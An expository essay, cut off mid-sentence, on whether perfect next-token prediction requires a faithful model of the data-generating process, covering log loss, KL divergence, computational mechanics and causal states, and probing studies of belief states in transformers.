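# Does perfect prediction require a perfect model? Predictive loss and the fidelity of models

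## The claim, and what "perfect prediction" and "perfect model" mean

A predictive model assigns probabilities to what will come next, given what came before. A weather service might give a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers train such a model by adjusting its internal numbers to lower its predictive loss, a score that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns from a very large collection of mostly human writing, and the score depends only on those next-token probabilities.

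Statisticians call whatever produced the data the data-generating process. For text, it includes the writers, what they knew and wanted, and the events they were writing about, most of which never appear on the page. How much of this process must a model get right to predict the data as well as possible? A model with the lowest possible loss provably gives the correct probabilities in every situation that occurs in the data. Researchers disagree about whether it must also get the causes behind the data right, or represent them in any particular way. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "perfect prediction" and "perfect model."

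### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when the company released GPT-4 in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports that the day after the release, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text." He described text as a projection of the world. A fuller transcript of the talk, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), includes the stronger claim that the more accurately the network predicts, the higher the fidelity of what it learns about people, their motives and their situations. His example is a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. A reader who has to predict that name needs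 to draw on the plot and the clues, because knowing which words usually follow which won't help much.

The example rests on an idea about compression. Engineers can turn a model's probabilities into a code for storing text, with short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones, so better prediction means a smaller file. Sutskever thinks a network cannot compress data really well without extracting its hidden structure. He pointed to an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Once the network predicted well enough, they found a single neuron in it that corresponded to the sentiment of the review. They had not trained the network to detect sentiment, so the result supports the claim. But tracking whether a reviewer liked the product lowers the loss because it helps predict the next words, and tracking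 a fact about the reviewer that the wording did not reflect would not lower it.

The claim also has a deductive form. If X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. Text models the world, in that "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A language model models text, so it models the world. The weak point is the word "models," which covers partial likenesses as well as exact ones. A street map that omits the insides of buildings still models a city, and a perfect copy of the map does too, but the copy adds no information about the insides. Likewise, a perfect model of text adds no information about what people never wrote down, which includes much practical skill. Different worlds might also have produced the same text.

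A more ambitious version of the claim considers all of the data together. On this view, the limit on what a predictor can learn is whatever the data jointly imply about how the world works, including things that no writer knew, however able. Much text consists of measurements, log files and experimental results rather than conversation or opinion. For example, generations of harbor clerks could record the height of the tide without understanding tides, yet their records together would carry a lot of information about the motions of the Moon and the Sun. This version is hard to fault as a statement about what can be learned from the data. It is weaker as a statement about what a predictor has to learn, because a sum of regular waves fitted to past heights can forecast the tide without representing the Moon as a body.

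In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made the narrower point that predicting a source can be harder than being the source. He was answering the common assumption that a model trained on human writing could become at most as capable as the humans who wrote it. People make errors when they talk, and a model with very low loss has to predict which errors. An actress can guess and perform a person's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person. Authors also spend hours on passages that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token, and the results section of a paper reports something its authors learned only by running the experiment. Some text even contains answers that nobody can compute quickly, such as the prime factors of a very large number.

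Two commenters on the post applied its argument to chess. One, titotal, imagined a model trained only on games between humans and predicted that it would learn to play as humans do and lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. The other, Tom Shlomi, replied that the order of the text matters. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can start by stating that White wins and let the model predict the moves.

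A small calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose White's human players choose a strong move half the time and a weak one half the time, and win 80 percent of games after the strong move and 20 percent after the weak one. Among the games White won, the strong move appears 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent of the time. So a model that predicts human games perfectly, given in advance that White won, plays the strong move 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the humans. It still gives no probability to moves that no human would play, so conditioning on a win can't make it play them.

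### What the loss leaves open

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that these models are best thought of as predictors and would become much smarter than humans in the limit. He added that the loss alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. A model might reason about the world to predict what a person would write, or it might reach good answers by predicting, step by step, what a person would write. To test this, Christiano suggested having a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict a person thinking step by step about the outcome. To the extent that the step-by-step version does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do people. He conceded that a model very close to the lowest possible loss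 would have almost no use for such copying. But he expected AI to become transformative well before that point, so how much models rely on copying is a question for experiment.

Christiano also objected to judging a model by the difficulty of its task. He described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the encrypted move and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. A program's winning a third of its games therefore isn't evidence that it can break codes.

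Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, raised a similar objection under the same post. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and imagining a mind that could succeed teaches an observer very little about those people. Kulveit argued that humans and language models both have limited computation, and that what matters is where they use it. Predicting a speaker's systematic errors may be worth the computation, and the simplest way to do it may be to reproduce the process that led to them. Predicting random slips would take far too much computation. This objection doesn't refute the claim about the limit, but it does undercut the common practice of working out what a perfect predictor would contain and then assuming that a good predictor contains most of it.

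A system trained on next-token prediction can contain more than facts about which tokens follow which. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares denying this to saying that people doing arithmetic are really thinking about reproduction, because evolution selected their brains for it. Prediction describes the training process, and the algorithm that training produces can look quite different. The essay's main evidence is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is good evidence that the model is more than a table of token frequencies. The essay also suggests that the inside of such a system probably looks like a world model,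 meaning a representation from which the states of an environment and their changes can be computed. The study is weaker evidence for this, because the length of a line is a fact about the page and not about the world the page describes.

Predicting text also differs from stating what is true, even when the prediction is perfect. Suppose that 70 percent of the texts that reach a certain point go on to repeat a popular falsehood. The model with the lowest loss gives the falsehood a probability of 70 percent, and a model that gave the truth more probability would have a higher loss. Or suppose that a model contained the cure for a disease that medicine cannot yet treat. Its best continuation of "The cure for this disease is" would still be that nobody has found one, because that is what people write. A better prompt can steer the model toward a different part of the existing literature, but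 none of that literature contains the cure.

Early in training, a model's predictions and its knowledge of the facts mostly improve together. They no longer do so once the remaining gains in prediction come from modeling writers' habits and mistakes. This argument is about outputs, though. To predict which writers will repeat a falsehood and which will correct it, a model may well have to represent both the falsehood and the correction, so it could contain the correct information even when its most likely continuation doesn't show it.

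### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

We need an exact definition of perfect prediction to sort out these arguments. The usual training score is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over the data. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a model that always gives probability one half to what happens has a loss of 1 bit per prediction.

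Consider a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Write P for the true distribution and Q for the model's, so that P(heads) = 0.8, and let the model use Q(heads) = 0.6. When the coin lands heads the model loses −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 bits, and when it lands tails the model loses −log₂ 0.4 = 1.322 bits. Its average loss is

0.8 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.854 bits per toss.

A model with the correct probabilities loses 0.322 bits on heads and 2.322 bits on tails, for an average of 0.722 bits. This average is the coin's entropy, H(P), and no predictor can average less without further information about individual tosses. The model that uses 0.6 averages 0.132 bits more, and this difference is its excess loss.

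The split works for any distribution. For each possible outcome x,

−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ P(x) + log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

Averaging both sides over outcomes that follow P gives

average log loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) and D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]. The quantity D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the expected extra loss from predicting with Q when the data follow P. For the coin it is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) = 0.332 − 0.200 = 0.132 bits, as before. The entropy belongs to the data and training cannot change it. Only the KL divergence depends on the model.

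KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The proof needs one fact about logarithms, which is that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = Q(x) / P(x) for each outcome that can occur, multiply by P(x) and add up:

Σ P(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)] ≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] ≤ 0.

The left side is minus the KL divergence (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), so the divergence is at least zero. If it equals zero, then every t must be 1, which means that Q(x) = P(x) for every outcome that can occur. (If the model gives probability zero to an outcome that does occur, its loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove.)

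Real predictors also use a context, the observations they have seen when they make the next prediction. Imagine a machine that lights a red or a blue lamp before each toss, each color half the time and at random. After red the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and after blue with probability 0.3. A model that ignores the lamp and always gives heads 0.55 matches the overall frequency of heads exactly. It still has an excess loss of 0.198 bits after red and 0.184 bits after blue, or 0.191 bits on average. In general,

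excess loss = Σ P(c) × D(P(·|c) ‖ Q(·|c)),

where the sum runs over contexts c, and P(·|c) is the distribution of the next observation in context c. Every term is zero or positive, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. A model with zero excess loss therefore has Q = P in every context that occurs with positive probability. Those contexts make up the support of P. A context outside the support has weight zero and drops out of the sum, whatever the model does there.

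The argument also applies to whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, which makes its log loss the sum of the losses on each token. For an endless sequence whose statistics do not change over time, the entropy rate is the lowest average log loss per symbol that any predictor using the past can reach.

"Perfect prediction" should mean zero excess loss, not zero loss, which is possible only when the source is fully predictable. Even a perfect predictor of the 80 percent coin has some loss, because one toss in five lands on the less likely side. The same distinction makes Kulveit's point about errors in speech more precise. Any randomness that remains given the context is part of the entropy, so failing to predict it adds nothing to a model's excess loss.

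### Why the choice of score matters

The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to the true distribution and no other. Under such a rule, a model has a positive expected penalty in every context where its probabilities are wrong, so its average penalty is zero only if its probabilities are right in every context on the support. Log loss is one such rule, and the Brier score is another. For a coin, the Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability of heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the true probability of heads is p and the model's is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest only at q = p.

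Accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome that the model ranks as likeliest actually occurs, is not strictly proper. For the 80 percent coin, every model that gives heads more than one half names the same likeliest outcome and is right equally often:

| Model's probability of heads | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 80% | 0.983 | 0.244 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.854 | 0.200 |
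| 0.80 (correct) | 80% | 0.722 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 1.340 | 0.196 |

A model can thus have the highest possible accuracy while its probabilities are badly wrong, so a perfect score on a test that counts only top answers does not show that Q = P. The table also shows that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect models differently, although they all give the best expected score to Q = P. Log loss is far worse for the overconfident 0.99 than for the underconfident 0.60, while the Brier score is slightly better for 0.99.

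### Five senses of "perfect model"

The machine with the lamp is simple enough to distinguish five things people might mean by a perfect model. One is a model that gives the right probabilities in the contexts that occur (0.8 after red and 0.3 after blue). Zero excess loss proves that a model is perfect in this sense, but doesn't prove that it is perfect in the other four.

A "perfect model" might instead mean one that keeps the right information about the past. On this machine, the next toss depends only on the current lamp. A model that also stores every earlier toss but never uses them makes exactly the same predictions as one that stores only the lamp's color. The two models have the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss which one stores unnecessary information.

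Whether a model has the right internal representation is a separate question. A table with two entries predicts the machine perfectly, and so would a detailed physical simulation of a weighted coin, provided it gave the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Christiano's question about where a model's useful thinking happens is about internal representation, and the answer could differ between two models that give identical probabilities.

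Sutskever seems to have had something closer to hidden causes in mind when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. A perfect model in this sense would also correctly predict the effect of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. If the lamp's current drives a magnet that biases the coin, forcing the lamp to red makes the probability of heads 0.8. Suppose instead that a hidden switch controls the lamp and the magnet separately. Then forcing the lamp to red doesn't affect the magnet, and the probability of heads stays at its overall average of 0.55. Both machines produce the same data as long as nobody intervenes on the lamp, so a model can have zero excess loss on those data and still be wrong about the effect of intervening.

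Finally, a perfect model might be one that is right in contexts that never occur. If the lamp is never green, P does not define a probability of heads after green, and the loss is the same whatever the model predicts there. This matters for one of Sutskever's arguments. When Patel asked him how next-token prediction could surpass human performance, he answered that a user could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and the network could extrapolate the answer from data about regular people, even if no such person exists. This might work, but text by a person who never existed is like the green lamp in that it never occurs, so low loss on everybody else's text does not guarantee the right answer. Whether the extrapolation works depends on how the model generalizes.

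Sutskever's later remarks on that subject are less confident. In another interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described pre-training data as the world "as projected by people onto text." But he also said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people," and that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less but knows it more deeply. Those models had not reached the lowest possible loss, so his remarks cannot refute a claim about that limit. They do suggest that, up to late 2025, models had become much better at predicting text without becoming equally good at generalizing from it.

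## What a perfect predictor must remember about the past

On the machine with the lamp, the next toss depends only on the lamp's current color, so a perfect predictor can forget every earlier toss. In most data, more of the past matters. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, describes exactly the least a predictor must remember to do as well as one that remembers everything. The process that generates the data can itself store more or less than this minimum.

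### Grouping pasts by what can follow them

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat a predictor's memory as a way of sorting pasts into groups. For example, a predictor that remembers only the last symbol puts pasts ending in 0 into one group and pasts ending in 1 into another. It can't tell the pasts in a group apart, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them.

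Most ways of sorting either lose useful information or keep useless information. To avoid both, put two pasts in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, however far ahead:

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past) for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield call these groups the causal states of the process.

The definition compares whole futures, but it is also relevant to a model that predicts only one symbol at a time. To predict well throughout a sequence, such a model has to keep any information that will matter later. Consider a source that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a predictor that discarded the first bit would predict the second just as well. But it could only guess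 the third, while a predictor that kept both bits could predict it with certainty.

A predictor can also work out its next causal state from its current one and the new symbol, without looking at the past again. Suppose two pasts belong to the same causal state and a 1 follows each of them. The two longer pasts must also share a causal state. If some later sequence were more likely after one than after the other, then "1 followed by that sequence" would have had different probabilities after the two original pasts, and they would not have been in the same causal state. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them on each symbol, form the epsilon-machine of the process.

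Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use the word "causal" in an extremely weak sense, taken from the philosopher David Hume, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. They replace Hume's unfailing regularity with a fixed set of probabilities. The construction does not cover interventions, so an epsilon-machine for the lamp and the coin would be the same whether or not the lamp's current drives the magnet.

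### A worked example: the even process

*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) illustrates these ideas with the even process. Its generator has two hidden states, A and B. From A, it either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length, as in 0110011110.

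An observer sees the symbols but not the states. When a 0 appears, the observer knows that the generator is in A, because only A can emit a 0 and the generator stays there when it does. Each later 1 switches the state, so the generator is in A after an even number of 1s since the last 0 (including none) and in B after an odd number. These two sets of pasts give different probabilities for the next symbol, so they are the two causal states. Here they match the generator's states one for one.

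We can now calculate how random the process is and how much memory it takes to predict. Write a and b for the long-run shares of time in A and B. The generator enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so b = a/2. The shares add up to 1, which gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. From A the next symbol is a fair coin toss, worth 1 bit of entropy, and from B it is certain. The entropy rate is therefore

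2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol.

The memory is the entropy of the causal states themselves, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the statistical complexity:

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

The statistical complexity measures how much information about the past a predictor must store, on average, to predict the future as well as possible. Even then, some uncertainty about each new observation may remain, and the entropy rate measures it.

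A predictor that reads only a fixed number of recent symbols can't always recover the state, because all of those symbols may be 1s (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010, *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*). A predictor that carries its state forward needs only two states, however long the run. The program in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* recovered both states from 10,000 symbols of output alone, using histories only three symbols long. Those histories were enough to show the transitions between the states, and applying the transitions repeatedly keeps track of runs of any length.

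The memory a predictor needs can also be much larger than the information the past carries about the future. Swapping the labels in the example, so that A emits 1 when it stays and 0 when it moves to B, while B still always emits 1, gives the golden mean process, in which two 0s never occur in a row. The state probabilities, entropy rate and statistical complexity are the same as before, though the last symbol is now enough to identify the state. But *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) puts the information that the past shares with the future at only about 0.252 bits, compared with 0.918 bits of memory. Either state can emit a 1 next, so the future often fails to reveal which state the process was in, but the predictor still has to know the state to give the right odds. In the even process the two quantities are equal, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is even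 from A and odd from B, so the future always reveals the state.

### Sufficient, minimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are sufficient for prediction, meaning that they predict the future as well as the whole past does. They do so because every past in a causal state gives the same probabilities for the future. No summary of the past can predict better, since a summary can't contain more than what it summarizes.

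They then show that any other summary that predicts equally well must be a refinement of the causal states, which means it can split a causal state into smaller groups but can't combine pasts from different ones. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than those distributions have on average. In the even process, a predictor that lumps A and B together has to give 0 its overall probability, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Its average loss is the entropy of that distribution, 0.918 bits, while a predictor that separates the states averages 0.667. Any group that mixes pasts with different futures raises the average loss in this way at some number of steps ahead, so a perfect summary can't contain one.

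Splitting a state increases the predictor's memory without increasing its loss. Suppose a predictor distinguishes pasts that end in 0 from pasts that end in a positive, even number of 1s. Both kinds of past belong to state A, and the next symbol is a fair coin toss after either, so the predictions are still perfect. The predictor now has three states, each occupied a third of the time, and its memory has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits instead of 0.918.

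Two more theorems follow almost at once. Because every perfect summary refines the causal states, the summary's current state determines the causal state. A quantity determined by another never has more entropy than the other, so no perfect summary needs less memory than the causal states. Any perfect summary that needs the same amount of memory must group the pasts in the same way, apart from the names of the groups, so the causal states are the unique smallest memory for perfect prediction.

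The theorems allow exceptions among pasts that together have probability zero, such as an infinite run of 1s in the even process. As with contexts outside the support, the loss doesn't constrain how a predictor treats these pasts. The proofs also assume that the process has discrete symbols and statistics that don't change over time, and that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and has no source of information except the past. Real text doesn't obviously meet these conditions.

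Even when the conditions hold, the theorems establish only which pasts a trained model with zero excess loss must distinguish. They do not determine what else it stores or how it encodes the groups.

### When a predictor can remember less than the generator

In the even process, the predictor's states match the generator's, but the two often differ. For example, a machine might have six gears that turn in a fixed order, each tossing the same 80 percent coin. A full description of the machine's state would have to include which gear is in position, which takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. But every past gives the same probabilities for future tosses, so a perfect predictor of the tosses doesn't need to represent the gears. The process has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero.

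Shalizi and Crutchfield measure memory by the smallest set of states that predicts perfectly, for the same reason. Anyone can add idle parts to a generator without changing its output, so the number of parts is not a property of the data. A perfect predictor needs only the distinctions that affect what it will observe. Many different mechanisms can share those distinctions, so the strong claim that perfect prediction requires a copy of the data-generating process is false.

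### When it must remember more: belief states

An observer may have to infer the generator's state, so a predictor's memory is not always just that state with the irrelevant parts removed. In the even process, an observer who knows the current state can determine the next one from the symbol emitted. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, call a generator unifilar if, from any given state, each symbol leads to at most one next state. Many simple generators are not unifilar.

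Their example is the simple nonunifilar source, which has two hidden states, C and D. From C, the source always emits 0, then stays in C or moves to D with equal probability. From D, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to C, again with equal probability. After a 1, the observer knows the source is in C. But after the 0 that follows, the observer can't tell whether the source stayed in C or moved to D.

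The best the observer can do is to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far. Bayes' rule says how to update it. For each hidden state the source might now be in, add up the probabilities of all the ways of getting there while emitting the observed symbol. Then divide by the total, so that the beliefs again add up to 1. Jurgens and Crutchfield write the rule as

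new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the old belief as a row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The column of ones in the denominator just adds up the entries above the line, and that total is the probability the observer had given to x.

Suppose that the observer has seen a 1 followed by a single 0, and believes that C and D are equally likely. Another 0 arrives. The source could have been in C and stayed there, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Or it could now be in D, either because it moved there from C (1/4) or because it was there already and emitted a 0 (1/4). The total is 3/4, so the new beliefs are 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. The pattern continues as follows:

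| 0s since the last 1 | Belief in C | Belief in D | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| n | 1/(n + 1) | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) |

The probability in the last column is different in every row, so no two rows can share a causal state, and this two-state source has infinitely many causal states. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) describes them as a counter of the 0s since the last 1. The source spends half its time in each hidden state, so its state has an entropy of 1 bit. The counter equals n with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², so its entropy is about 2.71 bits, and a perfect predictor needs nearly three times as much memory as the source.

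Even with all that memory, a predictor that sees only the symbols does worse than one that sees the hidden state. With the state visible, the next symbol is certain in C and a fair coin toss in D, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. With only the symbols visible, averaging over the rows of the table gives an entropy rate of about 0.678 bits. Perfect prediction from the past therefore requires exactly as much uncertainty about the hidden state as the evidence warrants.

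Even an observer of a unifilar source can be uncertain of its state at first. Someone who starts watching the even process partway through begins with the long-run shares, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the first symbol is a 1, the beliefs become 1/2 each. A second 1 returns them to 2/3 and 1/3, and they keep alternating until a 0 appears. From then on, the observer always knows the state. With the simple nonunifilar source, the observer is certain for only one symbol at a time, and with most sources that have several hidden states, the observer is never certain. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that a typical finite nonunifilar generator has uncountably many belief states, often arranged in a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

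A belief state determines the probabilities of every possible future, so two pasts that lead to the same belief always belong to the same causal state. But two pasts in the same causal state can lead to different beliefs if those beliefs differ only about idle parts of the generator, such as the six gears. Once we remove such redundancy, belief states and causal states generally coincide. This makes Sutskever's detective story more precise. To predict the culprit's name as well as possible, a reader needs the right probability for each suspect and must update those probabilities correctly with each clue. The reader doesn't need to identify the true culprit, which isn't always possible before the last page.

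### Looking for belief states in transformers

The theory describes ideal predictors, but a trained network might reach low loss in some other way. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues were the first to test whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain belief states. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in data from generators whose belief states they could calculate exactly.

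It isn't obvious that a transformer should contain belief states. The theorems apply most directly to a recurrent network, which carries one running summary forward and loses whatever the summary leaves out. A transformer can look back over its whole context at each prediction, so it could in principle recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers much less clear, and they treat the presence of belief states as a hypothesis to test.

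Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. As tokens arrive, an ideal observer's belief jumps around the triangle, and the points it visits form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that each layer adds to at each position in the text. They then fit a linear probe, a linear regression that estimates each coordinate of the ideal belief from a weighted sum of those numbers. Plotting the probe's output for the last layer reproduced the fractal.

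A flexible enough regression can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the probe's error fell as the network's loss fell. A probe fitted on 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. They also shuffled the beliefs, pairing each input with another input's belief. The regression then put every point near the middle of the triangle, which shows that it couldn't draw the fractal without information from the network.

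The Mess3 result is less conclusive than it looks in the picture. In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give next-token probabilities that are far apart. So a network that represented only those probabilities would have much of the same geometry, and any network with low loss has to get them right.

The other process in the study, RRXOR, is a better test. This is the source described earlier, which emits two random bits and then a bit that shows whether they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. If the network represented only those probabilities, its representations of these states would be alike. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of different belief states with the distances that the theory predicts. The theoretical beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the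 distances (an R² of 0.95), and the next-token probabilities accounted for only 31 percent. The network had kept information that was useful for later predictions but not for the next one.

The researchers found all the RRXOR beliefs only when they gave the probe the residual stream from every layer at once. The last layer alone represented them poorly. This fits the theory, since the last layer only has to produce the next token and can discard information it doesn't need for that. However, a probe that reads every layer has several times as many inputs, which makes the test easier to pass.

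Shai and colleagues note that they found the beliefs in the network but did not test whether it produces them by Bayesian updating. They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts RRXOR perfectly, yet a linear probe can't read out its belief states. So a network can reach a perfect loss without storing beliefs in a linearly readable form, and it is an empirical finding that the trained networks stored them that way. The generators were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

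### From toy processes to language models

Real text has an enormous number of possible hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that the beliefs for a board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could represent them only in compressed form.

A predictor can compress what it remembers by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. Ten independent processes with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so a joint belief takes 59,048 numbers. Ten separate beliefs take two numbers each, or 20 in total, and lose nothing as long as the observations don't tie the parts together. Representations split up this way are usually called "factored", and the group behind the 2024 study has since published *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026). *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which looks for factored representations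 in transformers that model interacting agents, also describes a related result from another experiment. Transformers trained on constrained random walks first computed a summary of the past that was sufficient for prediction, then turned it into probabilities. The summary was the same across variants of the task. This is close to what we would expect from the theory, because computing the causal state is the work that different predictions about the same process have in common.

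Two other studies from 2026 moved closer to real language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used off-the-shelf models instead of training small ones for the purpose. It gave them very long sequences from 40 generators with hidden states, so the models had to work out each process from the context alone. After at least 15,000 tokens of each sequence, it fitted linear probes to the residual stream at 1,000 positions and tested them on 4,000 others. The probes recovered the belief states far better than they recovered shuffled or random ones.

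This study also addressed the weakness in the Mess3 result. For each process, the researchers calculated how much more information a belief state contains than the controls do, and compared this with how much more the probes recovered. The two amounts rose and fell together across all 40 processes. In a case where, according to the theory, the belief adds nothing to the next-token probabilities, the probes recovered nothing extra. This is much stronger evidence than a single good fit, because a probe that succeeded only through its flexibility would not be expected to fail where the theory predicts. However, the researchers fit a new probe for every sequence, so their result shows that the beliefs can be read out of the activity within a sequence, but not that a model stores them in the same place from one sequence to the next.

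*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) replaced strings of arbitrary symbols with text that resembles ordinary writing. A hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced the text. The researchers tested whether a model trained on this text (the student) tracked the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each state. A linear probe fitted on 4,000 documents that the student had not seen recovered those probabilities on 1,000 more.

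The controls in this experiment show why it matters whether a probe tests for the most likely state or for the full belief. In one control model, a probe could predict the current state from the model's activity better than chance, but the match to the ideal observer's beliefs was poor. Another control had been exposed to the eight states as often as the student. It could estimate the active state well after enough tokens, because by then the evidence makes the ideal belief close to certain. A model can therefore pass a test for the most likely state without having the right uncertainty about it, just as it can have perfect accuracy with the wrong probabilities.

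The student's beliefs were a noisier version of the ideal observer's. The hidden variable influenced the words, as sentiment did in the Amazon reviews. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models infer hidden facts that help them predict text, but not that they infer facts that have no effect on the text.

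## How a cruder model comes close to the best loss

The student's noisy beliefs are typical of trained networks, which can get near the lowest possible loss without reaching it. The theorems about causal states assume an excess loss of exactly zero, so they don't apply directly to such a network. A small excess loss still limits how wrong a model's probabilities can be on average. But the probabilities can be far off in rare contexts, and a model can have a small excess loss without learning a rule that every sequence in the data obeys.

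### From excess loss to errors in probability

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the 80 percent coin and the model that gives heads 0.6, it is 0.2. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of the KL divergence, measured in nats:

total variation distance ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2).

The coin model's divergence of 0.132 bits is 0.0915 nats, so the inequality limits the distance to at most 0.214, slightly more than the actual 0.2.

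The same limit holds for averages over contexts, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per symbol therefore has an average total variation distance of at most √0.005, or about 0.07. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.57 on every toss of a fair coin comes very close to this limit, with an excess loss of 0.0099 nats and a constant error of 0.07. Because excess loss grows roughly with the square of the error, a model whose excess loss looks negligible can still make errors that a gambler would notice.

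Pinsker's inequality also limits how often large errors can occur. If the distance in some context is at least one half, the divergence there is at least 0.5 nats. A model whose divergence averages 0.01 nats can therefore make errors that large in at most 2 percent of cases.

Over a long sequence, small losses add up. The chain rule for KL divergence makes this exact:

D(P‖Q) for n symbols = the sum, over the n positions, of the expected D(P‖Q) for the next symbol.

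At 0.01 nats per symbol, a sequence of 1,000 symbols has a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the gap between the true and predicted probabilities of any event to √5, or about 2.2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance of fewer than 535 heads is about 99 percent, but under the model that uses 0.57 it is about 1 percent. So a model can be close to the truth about each next symbol and almost completely wrong about some properties of a long sequence, even before it has to continue from its own mistakes.

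### Errors in rare contexts

Suppose that in one context in 10,000 the next symbol is certain, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.5. The model's excess loss in each of these contexts is 1 bit. If it predicts perfectly everywhere else, its average excess loss is 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001 bits per prediction. A test set of 100,000 predictions would contain only about ten of these contexts. The loss is the same whether the errors concern punctuation or the dose of a drug.

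This works only because the model is unsure in those contexts. A confident error costs much more:

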